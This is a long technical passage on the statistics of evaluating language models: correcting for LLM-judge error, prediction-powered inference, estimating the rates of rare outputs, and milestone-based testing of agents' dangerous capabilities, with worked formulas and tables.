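The corrected rate is noisy but attractive, because an evaluator can measure Se and Sp once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even if the new model is much better or worse, provided that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's data show the risk of relying on that condition. A shared correction increased Gemma's false deficit in biology from 12.7 points to 33, which is about 12.7 divided by the g measured on Qwen's answers. Correcting each model separately avoided this confident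 mistake, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting g for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one offers little reassurance. On mathematics questions, where the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, the intervals for the difference in g included zero. Gemma was still significantly behind, by 3.8 to 8.9 points, in both the raw scores and the scores adjusted with the shared correction. The check may also lack power, since detecting the gap between 95% and 90% sensitivity in the earlier example would take about 430 hand-labelled correct answers from each model. With that many labels, an evaluator could compare the models directly.

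### Judging every answer and labelling some

A better use of human labels is to let them count as data about the model, as well as about the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, plans evaluations this way in two stages:

1. The judge scores all N answers.
2. People score a random subset of H answers.

The evaluator predicts the human score of every answer from the judge's score and averages the predictions. The evaluator then uses the labelled answers to estimate how far off the predictions are on average, and corrects the average by that amount. The estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluator chose which answers to label at random, with known probabilities.

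Poor predictions do make it less precise. Let σ² be the variance of the human scores and R² the squared correlation between the human scores and the predictions. The squared standard error is

σ²/N + (1/H − 1/N) × σ² × (1 − R²)

The first term is what remains if people label everything. The second is the price of labelling only H answers, and it vanishes if the judge predicts perfectly. To match an evaluation with H* human labels and no judge, set the expression equal to σ²/H* and solve for H:

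H = H* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × H*/N)

In Kim's example, H* is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judged answers, 65 human labels are enough, and with 400, about 93 are needed. The number of human labels needed, H, cannot fall below H* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge scores.

This formula treats all answers as independent. When the model answers each question K times, the first term becomes the usual (between + within/K)/n. For 500 questions with four answers each and evenly spread success rates, labelling all 2,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.6 points. With an R² of 0.7, labelling 400 of them gives 2.0 points and labelling 200 gives 2.4.

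A judge can be reliable on some kinds of answers but not on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 over 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The evaluator should label more answers where the judge predicts human scores poorly. If the human scores vary equally in all groups, the cheapest design labels a share of each group proportional to that group's √(1 − R²).

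Kim illustrates this with two groups of 500 answers, one with an R² of 0.8 and one with 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Labelling the same share of both groups would take about 101, so the uneven split saves around 8%. The saving is 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and just over 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. Kim instead compares the 94 with a design that needs 195, which exaggerates the saving because that design puts most labels where the judge is already good.

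Grouping answers still takes little effort and is easy to explain. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding more elaborate corrections only if the gains justify the extra work.

The main danger is that the pilot overestimates R². If the evaluator plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 labels and 2,000 judged answers are as informative as 126 human labels instead of 200, and power falls from 80% to about 60%. Kim suggests planning with a conservatively low R².

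### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a different approach that leads to nearly the same design. It starts with the judge's average score on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference, human score minus judge score, on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 121 and people pass 100. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is 10.5 points higher than the human rate, so the estimate is 60% minus 10.5 points, or 49.5%.

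A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With a constant labelling rate, PPI++ has the same large-sample variance as Kim's design. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the resulting rule of thumb, which is equivalent to Kim's lower limit: when judged answers are plentiful, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction R².

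The next table compares the methods for a true rate of 50% and the judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7. Each method can use 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels and 1,000 more that only the judge has scored.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | 1.5 points |
| Corrected rate | about 50% | 5.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | 3.5 points |
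| PPI++ | about 50% | 2.9 points |

The raw score looks the most precise, but it is the only estimate that is wrong on average. With PPI++, the 200 labels give about as much precision as 290 labels would on their own, a number that *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the corrected rate in large samples. The corrected rate uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge errs, although they can also be used to estimate directly how often the model is right.

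Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same mix of answers as the evaluation. If the 200 labels came from an older model with a true rate of 75%, this judge's errors would cancel and the measured correction would be zero. A new model with a true rate of 50% would then still score 60% under the basic version. Lee and colleagues prefer the corrected rate for this reason, but that rate relies on the judge having the same error rates on every model, which it did not have in Fiedler's comparison. Labelling a random sample of each new model's answers avoids both problems and seems worth the effort.

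Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using six machine-translation datasets in which people had scored every output. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 without, then compared pairs of translation systems. The 95% intervals computed only from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

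For a comparison, the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%. In resampling tests, this measure closely tracked the labels actually saved. MetricX, a trained metric, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older metric based on word overlap.

Pairing remained valuable with prediction-powered inference. Giving the two systems different segments raised the variance by 16% to 181% with human scores alone and by 11% to 167% with prediction-powered inference, depending on the dataset.

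In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual bell-curve test gave too many false positives when there were few labels, partly because the same labels are used to compute the estimate, the weight and the variance. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores, was more reliable but had less power.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with Mistral Large as judge correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. PPI++ gives little weight to a judge that weak, so the overestimate may come from the particular answers in the labelled set.

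### When a weak judge saves almost nothing

For right-or-wrong scores, the judge's error rates determine R²:

R² = g² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

The table gives the largest share of human labels that a judge can save if Se and Sp are equal.

| Se and Sp | True rate 50% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 64% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 4% | 1% |

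A judge that is right 70% of the time reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a sixth. Real judges can be about this weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred on the voting site LMArena, and it agreed with them 68.34% of the time. If the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, R² is 0.13, and the judge could at best reduce the number of human votes needed from 1,000 to about 870. A better judge might not help much, because people disagree about such answers and no judge can fully predict a single person's vote.

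The cost of judging reduces the saving further. Suppose a human label costs $2, and sampling and judging an answer costs two cents. Then 200 human labels cost $400. With an R² of 0.7, the cheapest design with the same precision uses 70 labels and about 1,060 judged answers, and costs around $160. With an R² of 0.13, it uses 181 labels and 700 judged answers and costs about $375, and the $25 saved might not cover the pilot needed to estimate R².

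An excellent judge saves few human labels when there are few answers to grade. If each answer takes a 15-hour agent run, there is no large pool of unlabelled answers for the judge to score. Having a person check every run then adds little to the total cost and removes the need to correct for the judge's errors.

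## Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Some outputs matter even if a model produces them only once in 10,000 answers, because a widely used model gives far more answers than that. An evaluation with a few hundred answers will usually contain no such output, so it can neither estimate the rate nor show that it is zero.

### What plain sampling costs

Let p be the probability that one answer contains the output. The probability that N independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when Np is 3.0. An evaluator who sees no occurrence in N answers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/N. (This bound is one-sided. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is 3.7/N.) By the same equation, an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once needs 3/p answers.

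Estimating p takes more. The standard error of the observed rate, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of occurrences, relative precision depends only on how many occurrences the evaluator collects. Eleven give a relative standard error of 30%, and a hundred give 10%. Reaching a relative standard error of r takes

N = 1/(p × r²)

answers, or 111,000 for p = 1 in 10,000 and r = 0.3.

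The sample-size formula for separate questions still applies when comparing two models. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001², or about 23,500 answers per model. Detecting the same gap of 0.1 percentage points near a rate of 50% would take about 3.9 million answers per model, because scores vary much more at that rate.

| Rate p | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing one | Answers for a 30% relative standard error | Answers per model to tell p from 2p |
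|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,100 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 111,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 11 million | 24 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 11 billion | 24 billion |

Showing that a rate is below a limit also needs a power calculation. Suppose a developer wants to show that an output occurs less than once in 10,000 answers. Zero occurrences in 30,000 answers would show this, but a model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 produces that result only 22% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 produces at least one occurrence about a quarter of the time. For 80% power at a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the developer needs about 194,000 answers and can allow up to 12 occurrences.

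The grader must very rarely flag harmless answers. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, an evaluation of 111,000 answers produces about 1,100 false alarms and 11 real cases. People then have to check every flagged answer, which is feasible at this scale. This check will not find the cases that the grader missed. If the grader catches only 90% of real cases and flags none in N answers, the upper bound on their rate rises from 3/N to 3.3/N.

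### A million answers to ten prompts

These figures do not apply when many of the answers come from the same prompt. Suppose that 1% of prompts produce the output in 1% of their answers and all other prompts never produce it, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who samples 100,000 answers to each of ten random prompts has a 90% chance of drawing none of the prompts that can produce the output. The evaluator would then see no occurrences in a million answers and conclude from the 3/N rule that the rate is below 3 in a million. The true rate is about 33 times that limit.

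The intraclass correlation in this example is only 0.01, but with 100,000 answers per prompt the design effect is about 1,000, so the million answers provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If the output never occurs on the ten prompts, as many as 26% of all prompts could still be dangerous.

Using 30,000 different prompts once each would give a 95% chance of seeing the output. If a new prompt costs as much as an answer, the earlier budget formula gives ten answers per prompt, because the variance within prompts is 100 times the variance between them.

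Sampling one prompt many times makes sense when the claim is about that prompt, such as a fixed instruction that an agent receives every day, or when an evaluator needs a separate rate for each question.

### Sampling until the tenth success

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) needed such rates to predict how pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, grows with the computing power used in training. They tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 random problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, with k up to 10,000.

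For each problem, they drew at least 2^14 (16,384) answers from every version of the models. If fewer than ten of these were successes, they kept sampling until they had ten successes or 2^15 (32,768) answers. The minimum ensured that there were more answers than the largest k.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that with N answers to a problem, a pass rate below 1/N will probably look like zero. At a rate of 1/N, the evaluator sees no success 37% of the time, and at a tenth of that rate, 90% of the time. A problem without a success in 32,768 answers may still have a true rate of up to 1 in 11,000. Its estimated pass@10,000 is then zero, although the true value could be as high as 60%. A single success would raise the estimate to 31%. The estimate for any one hard problem is therefore almost meaningless, although these errors partly cancel in the average over 128 problems.

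Stopping at the tenth success requires fewer answers on easier problems and gives a relative standard error of about 32% whatever the success rate. It also biases the estimate slightly upward, because the last answer is always a success. If every problem ended at its tenth success, dividing ten by the number of answers would overestimate a low rate by 11% on average. Dividing nine by one less than the number of answers would remove this bias. With the study's minimum and maximum number of answers per problem, the bias in the pass rate is at most about 8%, which is small compared with the random error.

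If the claim is about all problems in GSM8K or MATH, using only 128 problems adds a standard error of up to 4.4 points to an average score. That was probably a reasonable compromise, because the study was mainly about how scores on the same problems change with scale.

### Sampling from a changed model

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare output with far fewer answers than sampling the original model directly. The evaluator draws answers from a changed model that produces the output more often. To correct for the change, the evaluator weights each answer that contains the output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one, and counts all other answers as zero. The average over all N answers is an unbiased estimate of the original rate, provided that the changed model can produce every relevant answer that the original can.

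Suppose only two possible answers, A and B, contain the output. The original model gives A with a probability of 2 in 100,000 and B with a probability of 8 in 100,000, so the output's rate is 1 in 10,000. The table compares two changed models.

| | Original model | Good changed model | Poor changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Probability of B | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.000004 |
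| Weight of A | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| Weight of B | 1 | 0.0004 | 20 |
| Answers for a 30% relative standard error | 111,000 | 33 | 1.8 million |

The good model makes both A and B 2,500 times as likely. A quarter of its answers contain the output, each with a weight of 1/2,500. Counting the other answers as zero, the average is 0.25/2,500, or 1 in 10,000. The only remaining noise comes from how many of the sampled answers are A or B.

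The poor model produces the output even more often, in 40% of answers, but almost always as A, and it makes B 20 times rarer than before. If the evaluator draws 1,000 answers, there is a 99.6% chance that none is B. The estimate is then about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of only 4%. In the other 0.4% of cases, B appears and its weight of 20 pushes the estimate to at least 2%, about 200 times too high. The method is unbiased, but almost every individual estimate is too low and looks precise.

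This danger grows with the length of the answer. A language model generates text one token at a time, so an answer's weight is the product of each token's probability ratio. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the changed model does, the weight is 1.1^50, or about 117.

The evaluator also needs the probability of each token under both models. A developer or anyone with the model's weights can get these easily, but an outside evaluator who receives only text often cannot.

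### 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) construct the changed model by training a copy of the original. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for moving away from the original model's probabilities. They adjust this penalty according to how unequal the weights are. If the penalty is too small, the copy concentrates on a few easily found answers, like the poor model above, and if it is too large, the event remains too rare. After training, they freeze the copy and draw new answers from it for the estimate.

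The method was tested on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events required one particular token to appear somewhere in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three particular tokens or a high score from a profanity classifier.

To check the estimates, the researchers needed the true rates, but measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would have taken about 100 billion answers. For single-token targets, they instead used the probability the model assigns to the target token at each step. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of its rate, even from text that never contains it. The resulting reference rates had relative standard errors of 0.74% for the rarest GPT-2 events at 50 tokens and 1.32% for the rarest Gemma-2 events.

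Yang and colleagues measure error by how many factors of ten separate an estimate from the true rate, so an estimate of zero has infinite error. The more common relative squared error can make a useless method look good, because a method that always estimates zero scores 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81.

For 60 GPT-2 events with rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates made from 128 answers each fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. This result is an average over events, and the 128 answers do not include the 38,400 used to train each copy. The estimates are too imprecise to compare two similar models, but they can distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million.

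The savings are largest for the rarest events. The next table shows how many GPT-2 answers it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column includes the compute used for training, so a value below 1 means that plain sampling used less compute.

| Event | Rate | Plain sampling | Importance sampling | Times cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 | about 1 in 32 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
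| Three tokens in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |

The first row averages over ten events, and its rate is the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale. The plain-sampling figures are all close to 3/p because, at this level of accuracy, plain sampling fails mainly when the event never occurs in the sample. Interpolating between the three-token events suggests that training is worthwhile only for events rarer than about 1 in 22,000. For more common events, it is better to sample more answers.

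The savings were also smaller for the larger model. At ten tokens and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 answers and GPT-2 needed 349. Requiring three tokens in any order was harder than requiring them in a fixed order because the copy has to cover every order. These results suggest the method will save less on large models and complicated events, which matter most for safety.

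The test events are also unusually easy cases. The shortcut gives the rate of a single token without training a copy, and it is easy to tell whether training is making that token more likely. An event such as an agent deleting important data after hundreds of steps has no such shortcut, and progress in training is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack reliable reference rates for realistic failures. They also warn that stable weights cannot show that the copy covers all the ways an event can happen, since the ways it misses do not appear in the sample. Their results are strong evidence that the method works for short texts and simple events, but a low estimate of an agent's failure rate would need independent support.

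Gains on more realistic events have so far been modest. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier method by Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed to estimate the rate by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs that occur about once in 10,000 answers.

### Too low or too high?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, draw prompts at random and estimate how often a model's next token is a particular token. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so all the variance is between prompts. The rates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the models are small, with one, two or four layers.

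Importance sampling over prompts often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no prompt that produced them. The paper's method works with the model's internal activations and splits the rare event into a series of more likely stages. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, it was more accurate than the strongest existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. The existing method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate.

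Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether overestimating or underestimating the rate is worse. For a safety decision, underestimating is usually worse. But a method that overestimates on test events may not do so on others, so its bias is a poor substitute for a safety margin. It seems better to choose the most accurate method and base the decision on a rate well above its estimate. The margin could then be set from the method's errors on events with known rates.

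### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 answers, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 300 occurrences in 100,000 answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict what happens at the larger scale from a small set of queries. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to that query, rather than only whether the behaviour occurred. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

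As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise. The paper finds that the logarithm of this probability follows a power law, with its magnitude shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The paper measures how the probability rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of 1,000 queries, then extends the trend to the top 0.001% to estimate the highest probability among 100,000 queries.

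For example, suppose that the probability of the behaviour is 1 in a million for a query at the top 1% and 1 in 10,000 for one at the top 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the logarithm shrinks in magnitude by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives −6.1 at the top 0.01% and −4.1 at the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

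Such a forecast is sensitive to the data because the top 0.1% of 1,000 queries is a single query. The table shows how the forecast changes for another set of queries whose worst query is different but whose value at the top 1% is still 1 in a million.

| Probability for the worst of 1,000 queries | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |

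Fitting the trend to all ten queries in the top 1% would make the forecast steadier, but ten is still a small sample. According to the paper, its forecasts can be sensitive to the evaluation set, and the outcome of a deployment is itself random. Even if a forecast of one expected occurrence is exactly right, there is a 37% chance of none.

Measuring the probabilities also takes many answers. With plain sampling, estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 30% takes 111,000 answers to a single query. In the example, a 30% error in either direction moves the forecast to 1.0% or 2.3%, a much smaller change than drawing a different worst query would cause. Adding queries would therefore improve the forecast more than collecting extra answers to the same ones.

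The trend describes the wrong population if the evaluation contains only ordinary questions and some users try to provoke the behaviour. If the queries are representative of deployment, the evaluator can test the method by using random subsets of 100 queries to forecast the worst of 1,000. Large errors would be a good reason to distrust a forecast for 100,000 queries, but small errors would support the trend only over a tenfold increase in queries, and the deployment forecast extends it over a hundredfold increase.

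## Testing a long task one milestone at a time

If an agent completes a long task only once in a thousand attempts, estimating that rate from full attempts takes as many samples as estimating the rate of any other equally rare output. But the agent may get from one milestone to the next fairly often. An evaluator can measure the success rate between each milestone and the next, then multiply these rates to estimate how often the agent completes the whole task.

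Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided each task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they set the agent up as if it had already passed the earlier ones and ran it ten times from there. In a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten runs at every milestone. From these forty failures per model, they calculated that fewer than 1 in 2,700 attempts at the whole task would succeed.

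Both models are long superseded, but the record shows how much evaluators can conclude from little data with this method, and what they have to assume. A full trial here means one attempt at the whole task from its true start, and a milestone run means one attempt at a single milestone.

### How the sample grows with the number of milestones

Let p_i be the probability that the agent passes milestone i once it has passed all the earlier ones. With m milestones, a full trial succeeds with probability p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m. The evaluator makes n_i runs at milestone i and multiplies the observed pass rates to estimate p.

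An observed rate has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. Dividing by p_i² gives its relative variance:

v_i = (1 − p_i) / (n_i p_i)

The milestone runs are independent, so the relative variance of the product is (1 + v_1)(1 + v_2)…(1 + v_m) − 1. When the v_i are small, this is close to their sum.

Now suppose that every milestone has the same rate q and gets the same number of runs, n. The sum is then m(1 − q)/(nq). Setting it equal to r², the square of the relative standard error that the evaluator wants, gives the total number of milestone runs:

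mn = m² × (1 − q) / (q × r²)

Running the full task instead would require (1 − p)/(p × r²) trials, where p = q^m. The number of full trials therefore grows exponentially with m, while the number of milestone runs grows only as m². The table uses q = 0.5 and r = 0.3.

| Milestones | Full trials that succeed | Full trials needed | Milestone attempts in those trials | Separate milestone runs needed |
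|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 33 | 50 | 44 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 340 | 670 | 280 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 11,400 | 22,700 | 1,100 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 11.7 million | 23 million | 4,400 |

With ten milestones, half of the full trials end at the first one and only one in 512 reaches the last, so full trials provide plenty of data about the early milestones and almost none about the late ones. The fourth column assumes that a trial stops at the first failure. A trial takes more work if the agent continues after a fatal mistake. The simple sum slightly underestimates the number of milestone runs needed, which the exact product raises from 1,100 to about 1,160.

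In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if the milestones are necessary steps, N runs at each milestone never give a noisier estimate than N full trials, whatever the success rates.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few milestones. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,024 trials, and an evaluator can cut the task into equally long and equally difficult parts, reaching a relative standard error of 30% takes as much work as about 11,400 full trials without milestones, 690 with two, 170 with five and 110 with ten. As the number of milestones grows further, the work approaches a minimum of about 77 full trials.

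When the rates differ, harder milestones should get more runs. The sum of the v_i is smallest when n_i is proportional to √((1 − p_i)/p_i), divided by the square root of the cost per run if costs differ. If an agent passes four milestones 90% of the time and a fifth 10% of the time, the fifth should get nine times as many runs as each of the others. The evaluation then takes about 210 runs in total for a relative standard error of 30%, compared with 525 if every milestone gets the same number.

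The method also helps to compare two models. Suppose one model passes each of ten milestones half the time and another succeeds twice as often in full trials. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 24,000 full trials per model. With milestone runs, the evaluator can multiply each model's milestone pass rates and compare the logarithms of the two products. Their difference, ln 2, has to equal 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 3,000 runs per model. If the better model's advantage is spread evenly, it passes each milestone 53.6% of the time, a difference too small to show clearly at any single milestone but detectable when all ten are combined.

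### What an unbroken record of failures shows

These formulas need at least one success at every milestone. If all runs fail at any one milestone, the estimated product is zero. The evaluator can still calculate an upper bound, as with a rare output that never appears in the samples.

To show with 97.5% confidence that a full trial succeeds at most 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 368 full trials that all fail, because 0.99^368 is just under 2.5%. With four milestones, three runs at each are enough, or 12 in total, if they all fail.

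The number is so much smaller because an agent that succeeds in 1% of full trials has to be fairly good at the individual milestones. If its success rates at the four milestones are equal, each must be 31.6% for their product to be 1%. Such an agent would fail all 12 milestone runs, three at each milestone, only 1% of the time. With two runs at each milestone, that probability would be 4.8%, which is too high. Unequal rates make 12 failures even less likely. If the agent passes one milestone only 10% of the time, it has to pass the other three about 46% of the time, and the chance of 12 failures falls to 0.3%.

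In general, for a bound ε on the success rate of a full trial, the number of failures needed at each milestone is

n = ln(1/α) / (m × −ln(1 − ε^(1/m)))

rounded up, where 1 − α is the confidence level. For small ε, the total is close to ln(1/α)/ε^(1/m), whereas full trials need about ln(1/α)/ε.

| Bound on one full trial | Failed full trials needed | Failed milestone runs needed (four milestones) |
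|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 368 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,900 | 36 |
| 1 in a million | 3.7 million | 116 |

The 2024 record shows ten failures at each of four milestones. If every milestone has the same success rate, the same reasoning puts the highest plausible rate at 8.8%, because the chance of 40 failures in a row would then be 0.912^40, or 2.5%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones is about 1 in 16,600. The published bound of 1 in 2,700 is higher because it comes from a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior for each milestone.

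A bound of 1 in 16,600 would not be credible from forty full trials alone. The bound depends almost entirely on the assumption that the milestone rates can be multiplied, and on how the agent would be used.

### When the agent can try again

An agent in the real world may get many attempts at a task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what an all-failure record implies about the probability that the agent completes the task within B attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

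Suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row to complete four milestones. In B attempts, such a streak can start at any of B − 3 attempts, each time with a probability of at most p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4, so the probability of completion is at most (B − 3) × p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4. At the highest rates compatible with the 2024 record, the product of the four rates is 0.0881⁴, and the probability of completion stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

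If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, which need not be consecutive. At a rate of 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record supports a 1% limit for only ten attempts. With 169 attempts at that rate, the agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

A single save point makes a big difference. If the agent keeps its progress after the second milestone but otherwise starts over, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' argument covers about 20 attempts.

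| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Attempts covered if failure resets everything | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The first column of results is slightly conservative because a failed pass sometimes uses up more than one attempt. For ten runs per milestone, a computer-assisted proof raises the figure from 169 attempts to 185.

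Under a full reset, doubling the number of failed runs multiplies the number of attempts covered by about 16, because the bounds for all four milestones are halved. If progress is kept, the number of attempts covered only about doubles. To show that a million attempts carry a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed runs under a full reset and about 16 million if progress is kept.

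The evaluator has to decide which case applies from the intended deployment, because the milestone runs don't show it. An intruder who loses access to a network after one mistake may have to start again, while an agent that writes software can save its files and return to them the next day. Unless something in the environment reliably erases the agent's work, it seems wiser to assume that progress is kept, even though the resulting bounds are much weaker.

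Save points also affect how to divide the runs among milestones. With enough attempts, an agent will almost certainly get past a short stretch between save points, so testing that stretch adds little to the bound. The longest stretch the agent must cover without failing matters most. In one example, a task has four milestones with a save point after the third, and the target risk is 1 in 10,000. If the agent gets more than about 285 attempts, the paper's basic rule needs the fewest runs when the evaluator ignores the last milestone.

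Steps that always succeed, such as a scripted installation, need no runs either. They also strengthen the bound if they come early and a failure resets everything, because the agent uses up attempts repeating them. In one six-step example with a budget of 100 attempts, counting these repeated attempts lowers the required number of failures from 78 to 63.

The bounds hold even if the agent changes its strategy between attempts, as long as its chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the rate in the milestone runs, whatever happened earlier. An agent that learns from its mistakes can break this condition, and so can a user who notices where the agent got stuck and gives it a hint.

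### A cause shared by every milestone

Suppose an agent refuses to work on a task in 80% of conversations and completes it in the rest, so full trials succeed 20% of the time. Each milestone run begins a new conversation, so it also succeeds 20% of the time, and the product of the four milestone success rates is 0.16%. The milestone method underestimates the success rate by a factor of 125, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

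The product is wrong because the rates are not the ones that the formula requires. Agents that have passed the first milestone are exactly those that did not refuse, and they pass the second one every time. Starting a fresh conversation at the second milestone loses this information. (Multiplying the accuracies of successive grading stages fails for a similar reason when the stages make the same mistakes.)

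Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone version of this problem. If a shared cause of this kind is possible, passing all the milestones can be as likely as passing one. Forty failures then give an upper bound of 8.8% on the success rate of a full trial, not 1 in 16,600, and the 12 failures that seemed to give a bound of 1% give one of 26%.

Refusals are easy to spot in transcripts, but other shared causes may not be. For example, the agent might settle on a good or bad plan in its first few messages, or the wording of the instructions might suit it unusually well. An evaluator can check for these causes by letting some runs continue through two milestones. If agents that have just passed the first milestone do much better at the second than agents that start there, the evaluator should not multiply the success rates without adjustment.

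### Are prepared states as hard as the real ones?

The comparison at the end of the last paragraph also tests the method's other main assumption, that prepared states are equivalent to the states an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a one-sided version of this assumption the transport assumption and stress that milestone runs do not test it. An upper bound on the success rate requires only that prepared states are no harder than those the agent reaches, while an estimate of the rate also requires that they are no easier.

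Either error is plausible. A person who prepares a state probably leaves tidy files and a correct solution to the previous step, while an agent that reached the same point alone may have left broken code. But that agent can also draw on its own notes and earlier attempts.

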